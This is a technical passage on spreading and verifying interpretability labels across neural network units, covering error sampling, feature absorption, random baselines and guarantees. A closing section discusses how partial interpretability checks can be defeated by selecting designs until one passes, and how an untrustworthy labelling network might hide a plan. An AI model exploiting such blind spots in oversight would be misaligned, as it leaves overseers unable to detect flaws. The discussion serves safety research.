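The cause of the error determines which units belong in step 3. If the seed label was wrong, every label that came from it is suspect. If an intermediate unit passed on a label that didn't fit, the labels on the units beyond it are suspect. If the comparison was misleading, for instance because the test photographs contained no fur rugs, the fault may affect labels from many seeds.

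In label propagation, a unit's score combines all the routes to all the seeds, so there is no single path to trace. Software can recompute the scores without the suspect seed or edge and list the units whose labels change, so that reviewers know which ones to recheck.

The sample in step 4 must be new. Suppose people find 12 errors among 300 labels and correct only those 12. If they check the same 300 again, they will find no errors, although about 4% of the other 99,700 labels are still wrong.

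Repeating the check until it succeeds can also make the error rate look lower than it is. If the error rate stays at 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A team that draws up to ten fresh samples, stopping at the first with no errors, has about a 40% chance of finding one and might then claim that the rate is below 1%.

One remedy is to plan the number of rounds in advance and require more error-free checks in each. A single round needs 299 checks without an error to rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. With five planned rounds, each needs 459.

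Another remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid no matter how often the team looks at the results or when it stops. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) combines such sequences with sampling that favours the groups where more checks would reduce the uncertainty most. In its experiments, this combination typically needed fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee. The advantage shrinks when the groups are similar. Each sequence applies to one fixed list of labels, so the team should start a new sequence after making corrections.

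### Checking labels by their relations

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed testing labels against each other using Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that took its staff more than 1,000 person-years to write by hand. After linking parts of a trained model to Cyc's concepts, people would test whether the model was consistent with Cyc's facts about those concepts. Consistency would be a good sign that the links were right, and people could recheck the links in any area where they found inconsistencies. Byrnes presented this as a brainstorm and did not explain how to run the test.

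In January 2026 Byrnes called the proposal badly outdated and pointed readers to a revised version that no longer depends on Cyc. The revision calls for the largest and best human-readable, open-source model of the world, which machine learning could help build. Byrnes gives this research three stars out of five. He thinks there may be a 50% chance that future programmers would not use such a resource, or would gain little from it over a mediocre one.

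A limited version of the check needs only a few facts and the units' activations. For example, every beagle is a dog, so an input that activates a "beagle" unit should normally activate a "dog" unit too. Many other dogs should activate only the "dog" unit.

Example:

A "dog" unit is active on 2,000 photographs. Unit J, labelled "beagle", is active on 200, and 190 of these also activate the "dog" unit, as expected because beagles are dogs. Unit L is also labelled "beagle" and active on 200 photographs, but only 20 of them activate the "dog" unit. Either L or the "dog" unit probably has the wrong label. Since J's label is consistent with the "dog" label, a person should check L first.

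Labels can pass this test and still be wrong. If J actually responded to floppy ears and the "dog" unit to fur, their activations could overlap in the same way. Testing more facts makes such a coincidence less likely, but a group of labels can be wrong and still be consistent with each other. For example, the labels "left" and "right" could be swapped throughout a network and still satisfy every fact that treats them alike.

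Even when a label is right, the unit may also not activate on exactly the things the label describes. In an SAE, a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one, so a "dog" feature may not activate on beagles because a "beagle" feature does. This is called feature absorption, and it is one of the two problems that *C²R* is designed to reduce. The network may also have learned something false, such as that whales are fish.

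The relational check takes little enough compute to run on all 100,000 labels. People can then examine the units that fail, but should record these verdicts separately from those for the random sample, because failing units are more likely to be mislabeled.

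## How spread labels go wrong, and how it shows

Different faults produce different patterns of rejected labels in a spot-check. For example, labels that drift are rejected more often the further they are from their seed, while a wrong seed leads to rejections that all trace back to the same unit.

### Drift over several hops

Similarity can fall quickly over several hops because the correlation between two units is the cosine of an angle, and these angles can add up. Each angle is between two vectors, one per unit, that list the unit's activation on every input minus its mean activation.

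Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives a lower limit for the correlation between units A and C from their correlations with an intermediate unit B:

*r*_AC ≥ *r*_AB *r*_BC − √((1 − *r*_AB²)(1 − *r*_BC²))

If the correlation is 0.9 at both hops, the correlation between the first and last units can be as low as 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. For *n* hops with the same correlation *r*, the lower limit is cos(*n* · arccos *r*), as long as *n* · arccos *r* is at most 180 degrees.

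| Hops of 0.9 | Largest possible angle | Lowest possible correlation | Product of the correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8° | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51.7° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 77.5° | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 103.4° | −0.23 | 0.66 |

The last column is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known about the units. For two hops, it is the midpoint of the possible range, 0.62 to 1. The lowest value occurs only if every hop turns in the same direction.

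Example:

Suppose dogs and snow appear in photographs independently of each other, and a seed responds only to dogs. Three further units respond to mixtures of the two:

- unit 1: 0.90 × dog + 0.44 × snow
- unit 2: 0.62 × dog + 0.78 × snow
- unit 3: 0.22 × dog + 0.98 × snow

If dogs and snow vary equally, each unit has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it. But dogs account for only 5% of the variation in unit 3, so "dog" is the wrong label for it.

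Drift shows up as an error rate that rises with the number of hops from the seed, provided the team has checked a sample of labels at each number of hops. The simplest remedy is to compare every labelled unit directly with the seed. Without that comparison, guaranteeing a correlation of 0.8 with the seed requires a correlation at each hop of about 0.95 for two hops, 0.98 for three and 0.99 for four.

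### Units that bridge two groups

A polysemantic unit can connect two unrelated groups in two hops. A reader's comment on a blog post by Giles (2015), *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive*, gives a simple example. Let A and B be independent with equal variance, and let C = A + B. C has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and B, though A and B are uncorrelated. If A responds to cats and B to cars, the label "cats" can spread from A to C and then to B.

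A strict correlation threshold prevents a label from spreading in two hops to a unit that is uncorrelated with the first. If the correlation at each hop is above 0.71, the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, so the first and last units must be positively correlated. At 0.8 per hop, their correlation is at least 0.28. Requiring units to be mutual nearest neighbours, without a minimum similarity, doesn't guarantee a positive correlation.

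The sign of a bridge is a group of rejected units that resemble one another but not the seed, and that connect to the seed only through one unit. People can confirm it by clustering the inputs that activate that unit most strongly. For each text, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies every number entering the neuron by the corresponding weight, then groups texts with similar results. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the activating texts into segments and clusters those. It found three distinct patterns in one neuron.

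A unit with several clusters is not always polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron for knives, forks and spoons, which share the meaning "cutlery", with one for dice and poetry. The paper describes the distinction as subjective. For label spreading, the practical test is whether one label fits every cluster.

The number of clusters also matters. *PURE* (2024) took the images that most strongly activated each of 2,048 neurons and divided them into two clusters per neuron. For a few hundred neurons, this made the images within each cluster much more alike. One neuron gained little because it had three meanings, so a test with only two clusters could miss it.

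Blocking a bridge from passing on labels stops the error, but it also cuts off units that should receive a label. An alternative is to replace the bridge with one node per cluster, each using only the activations on that cluster's inputs. The label "cats" can then spread from the cat node without reaching the car units.

### Labels that are too broad

A small SAE may have one feature for all punctuation marks. A larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this as an example of feature splitting. The label "punctuation" would be too broad for the comma feature.

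Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate what happens to similarity in a clean split, where exactly one part is active whenever the original would be. If a part accounts for a share *s* of the original feature's total squared activation, then

similarity = √*s*

This similarity is a correlation without subtracting the means, which makes little difference for features that are rarely active.

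Example:

A "dog" feature splits into a "beagle" feature, with 64% of its squared activation, and features for two other breeds, with 18% each. Their similarities to the "dog" feature are 0.80, 0.42 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the beagle feature gets the label "dog", which is too broad, and the other two get no label.

When a feature splits cleanly, its parts' squared similarities to the seed add up to 1. So if several units are never active together and their squared similarities to a seed add up to nearly 1, they are probably parts of the same feature. A person can then keep the seed's label, such as "dog", for the group and give each part a narrower one.

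Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but has gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature of Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a small component in the "starts with S" direction, and the feature activated strongly enough to add about as much of that direction as the general feature normally did. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

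The penalty on activations explains why training can produce such gaps.

Example:

Suppose the network represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE can rebuild this sum with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the one with a single feature has a lower penalty.

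Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE unit for the general feature did not activate if the specific feature was present.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs that were wider or used fewer features at a time. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the measure counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

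However, this explanation may be incomplete. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which features never merged in the way the theory predicts. None of the SAEs recovered all the true features, although they rebuilt the data almost perfectly.

Absorption affects similarity measures differently. In the example above, the general feature and the "short" feature are never active together, but their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71. Spreading labels by decoder similarity could therefore copy "starts with S" to a feature that responds to one word. In the real case, the "short" feature's cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, too low to pass most thresholds.

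Absorption shows when the inputs a unit misses have something specific in common, such as a single word or breed. The label should list these exceptions, and people should test them separately on each unit that receives the label, because another SAE may have different gaps. New training methods may reduce the problem. *C²R* and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) report less absorption, the latter by disrupting patterns of word co-occurrence. But these methods require a new SAE, and therefore new seed labels.

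### Labels tested on one kind of input

A label can be accurate in one language and fail in another. Serbian is well suited to testing this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A researcher can therefore change the script while keeping every word the same. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this in an experiment on Gemma 3 27B:

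1. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and made a paraphrase of each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.
2. The model read each version, and software recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.
3. Karne kept features that were active on both an English sentence and the Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described meaning rather than spelling or language.
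4. Software checked whether the same features were active on other versions of the sentence. A silent feature counted as a miss.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They also missed 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the words were identical. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

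Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper limit because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. The comparison between scripts does not have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used in the selection.

Karne also checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept at least partly. In the rest, the feature had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions, so the label was incomplete even in those languages.

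Language models wrote these labels, but a person who confirmed them only on English text could have missed the same gaps. Before relying on a label in another language, people should translate the test sentences and repeat the confirmation and the comparison between units.

### Same inputs, different effects

Two units can be active on the same inputs but push the output in different directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two SAE features' activations places no limit on the similarity of their decoder vectors, or the reverse. They also derive how both contribute to the effect on the output:

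effect similarity = co-activation × cos(*Jd*, *Jd*′)

Co-activation is the similarity measure used in the example of the split dog feature. The decoder vectors are *d* and *d*′, and the matrix *J* converts a small change in the layer into a change in the output. The formula assumes that *J* is the same for every input, so it is only a guide for real language models.

Example:

Two features are active at the end of questions, with a co-activation of 0.95. One makes "Yes" more likely and the other makes "Because" more likely. The cosine between their effects is 0.1, so their effect similarity is 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The label "questions" fits both, but the label "makes 'Yes' more likely" is false for the second.

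Under the same assumption, effect similarity cannot exceed co-activation. Software can therefore use low co-activation to rule out pairs, but it cannot use high co-activation to confirm that two effects match. Effect similarity also depends on when the features are active, so two features that promote the same word on different inputs have low effect similarity, even though a label about that word could be right for both.

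A spread label can be right about which inputs activate a unit but wrong about how the unit affects the model's output. This fault shows when the label passes every test on inputs, but changing the newly labeled unit's activation makes different words more likely than changing the original unit's activation does on the same prompts. The part of the label about inputs can stay, but the part about effects needs to be confirmed separately.

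### Convincing labels on meaningless units

A label can also fit a unit in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled a sample of features from each SAE. It then received texts with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature.

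In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time. Scores then fell almost to chance.

Labels on random networks can be correct. A random network still receives real text and can preserve differences between words, so a feature may respond reliably to a single word. A label naming that word would be correct, but it would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

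Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those of the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. This difference is a useful sign, but it cannot settle individual cases, because trained networks also have single-word features, such as the one for "short".

SAEs can also receive good scores without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

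The best remedy is to run the whole procedure, including the spot-check, on a randomised copy of the network. If people accept 96% of labels in the real network and 93% in the copy, the high acceptance rate is little evidence that the labels describe anything the network learned. A label has better support when its unit affects the network's output in a way that matches the label.

Top examples can create a similar false impression in a trained network. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. Many neurons seemed to have a clear theme within one collection of text, but the theme changed between collections. Neuron 221's top sentences in one collection suggested a theme of song titles, which was absent from its top sentences in a collection drawn from Wikipedia. The survey *Interpretability in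 Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

The BERT paper attributed the illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) later described the cause as subtle polysemanticity. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued that its results were less at risk because it studied neurons that promote a particular next word and used varied text. It acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

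Testing labels on random examples is a useful check. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments of text and left out the strongest examples. Sparse autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, so their labels had some value beyond the top examples, but less than the original scores suggested.

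### A wrong seed

Biologists have long dealt with copied errors in protein databases. Few proteins have been tested in the laboratory, so software often gives a new protein the description of one with a similar sequence. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found "putative" misspelled as "Putaitve" in 99 database entries. Of these proteins, 62 belonged to just eight families, which suggests that software had copied the mistake between related proteins.

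Substantive errors spread in the same way. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* cites an analysis of 37 enzyme families by Schnoes and colleagues, which found that about 40% of the sequences submitted in 2005 had wrong descriptions, compared with none in 1993. Most of the wrong descriptions had the right overall function but the wrong family, much as a wolf unit might get the label "dog" through spreading.

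Labels that experts have reviewed can still be wrong. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* cites a 2005 study that found errors in 33% to 43% of the annotations in SwissProt, a well-regarded database that experts annotate by hand. Estimates for bacterial databases were lower, at 6.8% to 8%. A person's confirmation is therefore not enough to exempt a seed from later checks.

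A wrong seed makes errors cluster, and a random spot-check can miss the whole cluster.

Example:

Suppose 250 seeds have each passed their label to 400 units, for a total of 100,000 spread labels. One seed's label is wrong, and so are all 400 copies. A random sample of 300 spread labels has a 30% chance of including none of the wrong ones. If people check one copy from each seed, they are certain to examine a wrong one and need only 250 checks.

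When a random sample contains errors, the team should list the seed behind each one. Suppose people reject 12 labels in this example. Even if the errors were unrelated, there would be almost a one-in-four chance that at least two came from the same seed. The chance that at least three did would be only about 1 in 300, so three rejections from one seed are a strong reason to test that seed again.

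The new test needs inputs that the original confirmation lacked, such as fur rugs for a "dog heads" seed.

### Finding the cause

A single rejection can have several explanations. Retesting the seed first makes sense because it takes one check and an error in the seed affects the most labels.

| Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Small differences add up over hops | More errors at each further hop | Compare each unit directly with the seed |
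| Bridge | A polysemantic unit connects unrelated groups | Rejected units resemble one another, and their paths share one unit | Block that unit or divide it into separate nodes |
| Feature splitting | Several units share what one unit did | The units are never active together, and their squared similarities to the seed add up to about 1 | Label the group, and give each part a narrower label |
| Feature absorption | A specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs | The missed inputs share a word or subtype | List the exceptions and test them on each receiving unit |
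| Limited inputs | People and software tested only one kind of input | The label fails in another language, script or collection | State the tested range, and repeat the tests before extending it |
| Different effect | Units with the same inputs push the output in different directions | Changing each unit makes different words more likely | Keep the label about inputs, and confirm effects separately |
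| Meaningless unit | The label reflects patterns in the text that the network did not have to learn | Labels do almost as well on a randomised network | Use the randomised network as a baseline, and test effects |
| Misleading top examples | The strongest inputs show only part of what activates the unit | The theme changes between collections or disappears in random examples | Use several collections and include weak activations |
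| Wrong seed | A person confirmed a false label | Several rejections lead back to one seed | Retest the seed on new inputs, and withdraw its copies if it fails |

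## What can be guaranteed about a label nobody checked

Suppose people check 300 labels, drawn at random from 100,000 spread labels, and find no errors. They might then want to rely on any of four claims:

- The average error rate is low.
- A particular label, such as "melanoma" on unit 7,012, is right.
- The label will stay right on new inputs.
- No other unit in the network responds to melanoma.

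The spot-check supports only the claim about the average error rate, and only for the labels on the list and the kinds of input people used. If 20 units carry the label "melanoma", the label could be wrong for all 20 and raise the average by only 0.02 percentage points. Labels can also fail on new kinds of input. For example, a label that fits English text may not fit Serbian text.

Even a separate sample of the unlabelled units is weak evidence that people have missed none with a rare meaning.

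Example:

A network has another 900,000 units without a label. People check 300 of them at random, and none responds to melanoma. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 900,000 do, which still allows up to about 9,000 units. If exactly one unit responds to melanoma, people would have to check 855,000 units at random to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

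Certainty is possible when two networks are identical except for the order of their hidden units, the units between input and output. In a simple network, layer *k* computes its activations *a*ₖ from those of the previous layer:

*a*ₖ = σ(*W*ₖ*a*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ)

Here *W*ₖ holds the weights, *b*ₖ holds constants, and σ is a function applied to each number separately. Let *P*ₖ be a matrix that only changes the order of a list. As *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) sets out, one can reorder every hidden layer by using

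*W*ₖ′ = *P*ₖ*W*ₖ*P*ₖ₋₁ᵀ and *b*ₖ′ = *P*ₖ*b*ₖ

The new activations are *P*ₖ*a*ₖ, the same numbers in a different order, and the output does not change.

Example:

A network has two hidden neurons, labeled "dog" and "car", and its output is 3 × dog − 2 × car. Someone swaps the neurons along with their incoming weights, and changes the output weights from (3, −2) to (−2, 3). A photograph that gave the activations (4, 1) now gives (1, 4), and the output is 10 both times. The label "dog" moves from the first neuron to the second.

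The moved label is exactly as accurate as the original, even on inputs nobody has tested. Any mistake in the original label moves with it. If people had found every dog unit in the first network, they would also know every dog unit in the second.

A network with *L* hidden layers of *n* units has (*n*!)^*L* possible orders, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). For two layers of ten units, that is about 13 trillion. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that software can match units by their weights, without any data, so it doesn't have to try every order. In an exact copy, each unit in the first hidden layer keeps its incoming weights even if the units are reordered. Software can therefore match the units whose incoming weights are identical, put that layer in order, and continue with the next. If all the weights agree at the end, that proves the networks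 are the same.

Small differences are enough to remove this certainty. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes two tiny networks that both return their input almost unchanged. One sends the signal through the first neuron in each hidden layer, and the other through the second. The first layer's incoming weights match exactly if the neurons stay in their original order, so a greedy method keeps that order and pairs a neuron that carries the signal with one that has no effect on the output. A label about the neuron's inputs would still be true after this mistake, but a label about its effect would be false.

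Separately trained networks differ much more. Their units can have different activation patterns even after being reordered to match as closely as possible, so copying labels between them requires other evidence.

### Testing one label on many inputs

A guarantee for a particular label has to come from tests of that unit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove one for methods that choose a label from a fixed list. Suppose software tests *m* candidate labels on *n* randomly drawn inputs. For each label, it measures accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is active exactly when the label fits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

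√(log(2*m*/δ) / 2*n*)

of its true value. For label precision, *n* is the number of inputs that activate the unit, and for label recall it is the number that fit the label.

Example:

Suppose software tests 1,000 labels on 10,000 photographs, with δ = 0.05. The measured accuracies are then within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones. If a unit is active on only 1% of photographs, 100 of them count towards label precision, and the margin for precision grows to 23 points. The narrow margin for accuracy is little help, because a label that fits no photograph would be 99% accurate.

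The guarantee covers new inputs only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. If a model judges whether the label fits each input, the margin does not include the model's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to find a small set of labels that probably contains the right one. Software draws 100 samples from the original inputs, allowing repeats, and chooses the best label for each sample. It then adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 choices. The guarantee requires the right label to be among the candidates and to fit better than every other label by a clear margin. Nobody knows in advance whether either condition holds for a spread label.

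The proof also treats the 100 results as independent, although they all come from the same original collection. If that collection contains no fur rugs, "dog heads" could win all 100 times for a unit that responds to fur.

### When labels can correct one another

Some theorems show that training on imperfect labels can reduce the number of errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) study a model that learns from another model's labels. Training rewards it for agreeing with these labels and penalises it for giving different labels to neighbouring items. Two items are neighbours if small permitted changes, such as cropping a photograph, can make them the same.

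The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is expansion, which means that any small group of items has many neighbours of the same true class. If *V* is a group that makes up a share *P*(*V*) of its class, and *N*(*V*) is the group together with its neighbours in that class, then

*P*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min{*cP*(*V*), 1}

where *c* is the expansion factor. The other assumption is separation, which means that a permitted change can move only a small share μ of items into another class.

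If fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong, and the expansion factor is above 3, then

new error rate ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × old error rate + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

In this formula, *c* is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller.

Example:

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, *c* is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the new error rate is at most 4.2%. If μ is 2.5% instead, the limit is 10%, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

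To see why, suppose 100 of 1,000 dogs have the wrong label "car". With an expansion factor of 6, these 100 and their neighbours include at least 600 dogs, so at least 500 neighbours have the right label. If a model labels the 100 and all their neighbours "car", its output differs from at least 500 right labels. If it labels them all "dog", its output differs only from the 100 wrong ones.

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to new kinds of items, for example from poodles to Labradors. The starting labels can be entirely wrong for Labradors, as long as they are informative for poodles and expansion connects the two breeds. When the expansion factor is at least 2, the error rate on the new items is at most 24*r*μ/γ, where γ is the right label's lead over any other among the original items and *r* limits how much more common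 any group of items can become. With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 4.8% if μ is 0.1% but 48% if μ is 1%, so the guarantee is useful only when the classes are very well separated.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) also covers items that start without any label. It requires the model to treat most, but not necessarily all, neighbours alike. An example in the paper shows why the choice of model matters. Texts start with a positive label if they contain "incredible" and a negative label if they contain "horrible". A model that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing about other texts. A model that starts from a better representation of sentences corrects some of the errors and does reasonably well on texts with neither word.

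### Why these assumptions are hard to verify for units

All three papers deal with inputs such as photographs and texts. Applying the theorems to label spreading would require treating units as the items, which raises several problems.

A slightly cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but there is no comparable list of changes that turn one unit into another with the same meaning. The similarity graph could supply the neighbours instead, but it may connect fur units to dog units, which would violate separation. Polysemantic units also violate Wei and colleagues' assumption that each item has exactly one true label.

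Expansion is difficult to check even for photographs. Wei and colleagues point out that checking it requires the whole population, so they used a network that can generate unlimited images. When they searched only a fixed set of 100,000 generated images, the nearest neighbours were much further away. Software could examine every unit in the network being labelled, because the number of units is finite, but expansion concerns neighbours with the same true label, and nobody knows the true label of an unchecked unit.

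Lang and colleagues prove that their version of expansion can, in principle, be checked from a finite sample. Checking it for units would still require people to confirm enough labels to tell right ones from wrong ones.

A wrong seed causes the most serious problem. If the only 400 fur units all received the label "dog heads" from the same seed, the error rate in the class "fur" is 100%, but the theorem requires it to be below a third. Scattered errors can be corrected when most neighbours have the right label, but here all the neighbours have the same wrong one.

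### Several explanations for the same network

A label may also claim that a unit performs a particular step in the network's computation. Such a claim can remain uncertain even if people can examine every weight and activation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so software could list a large number of possible explanations. The researchers searched in two ways:

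- They looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. There were 85. In each circuit, they could assign logical operations to the neurons in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations.
- They started with two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each one, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They then replaced the activations of these neurons with activations from other inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, 159 assignments passed perfectly.

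Example:

In an invented example, a neuron with inputs A and B has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron represents "A or B" with a cut-off at 0.5 and "A and B" with a cut-off at 1.5, and each label describes its activations perfectly at that cut-off.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations. Large language models learn far more tasks than these small networks, so they might have fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

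They also discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. If people only want to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations may work equally well. Similarly, classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

This defence works well for labels that describe what activates a unit. "A or B, above 0.5" and "A and B, above 1.5" can both be true of the same neuron, and people can test each one. It is weaker for a label such as "computes A or B as a step towards XOR", because another explanation may give the neuron a different step. In a larger network, explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree on untested ones.

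### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network can have many explanations. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, Congruity, estimates whether two networks have equivalent explanations without having to state what these are:

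1. Software makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on a chosen task.
2. It measures the distance between two networks by how poorly a linear mapping converts the hidden activations of each into those of the other.
3. It checks whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.
4. It repeats this *n* times. If *s* is the number of times the answer was yes, congruity is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

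Each round has two comparisons, one for each network. If the explanations are equivalent, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so *s*/*n* and congruity are both near 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count.

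They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task differently. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

The paper also proves limits on the distance *D* between two explanations, which measures how far apart the networks that implement them can be. If *d* is the distance between the two networks' activations, then

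(*d* − *e*) / (*K* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + *d* + *e*

The terms have the following meanings:

- *e* combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in converting between activations and outputs.
- *K* limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations.
- κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much networks with the same explanation can differ.
- ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations.

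These limits hold only if *K* and the difference between the outputs are finite, and if the activations reveal, to within the error ω, the parts of the circuits that *D* compares.

Example:

Suppose *e* = 0.1, *K* = 1, κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.5 and ω = 0. If *d* is 0.9, *D* is at least 0.4, so the explanations must differ. If *d* is 0, *D* can still be as high as 1.1.

A large difference in activations can prove that two explanations differ. Similar activations prove that the explanations are close only if the possible implementations of each explanation differ little from one another.

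The result could help people who spread labels decide which network to study. If a small Pythia model and a large one solve a task in equivalent ways, people can work out the explanation in the small one. But the equivalence does not show which units of the large model should receive the labels, because the linear mapping can mix units together. The result also applies only to the chosen task, and the software must already have information about which parts of each network matter for that task.

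### Whether partial knowledge is enough

None of these results guarantees that people have found every unit with a given meaning in a separately trained network. In the discussion of *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, John Wentworth argued that most of the value for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, lies in such a guarantee. If people can check only part of a network, they cannot safely use the check to choose between designs. They may keep trying designs until the check finds no problem, and end up with one whose problem is in the part they can't check.

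Example:

A check detects a dangerous flaw in 90% of the networks that have it. A team builds up to 20 networks, all with the flaw, and stops at the first one that passes. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that one passes.

One commenter argued that partial knowledge helps even when people use an untrustworthy network to label another, because checking some of the labels makes it harder for the labeling network to hide a plan. Another argument in the discussion was that people can verify a proposed match between two structures themselves, so the software would direct their attention to interesting parts of the network. Wentworth thought partial methods would be useful mainly if they led to more complete ones.

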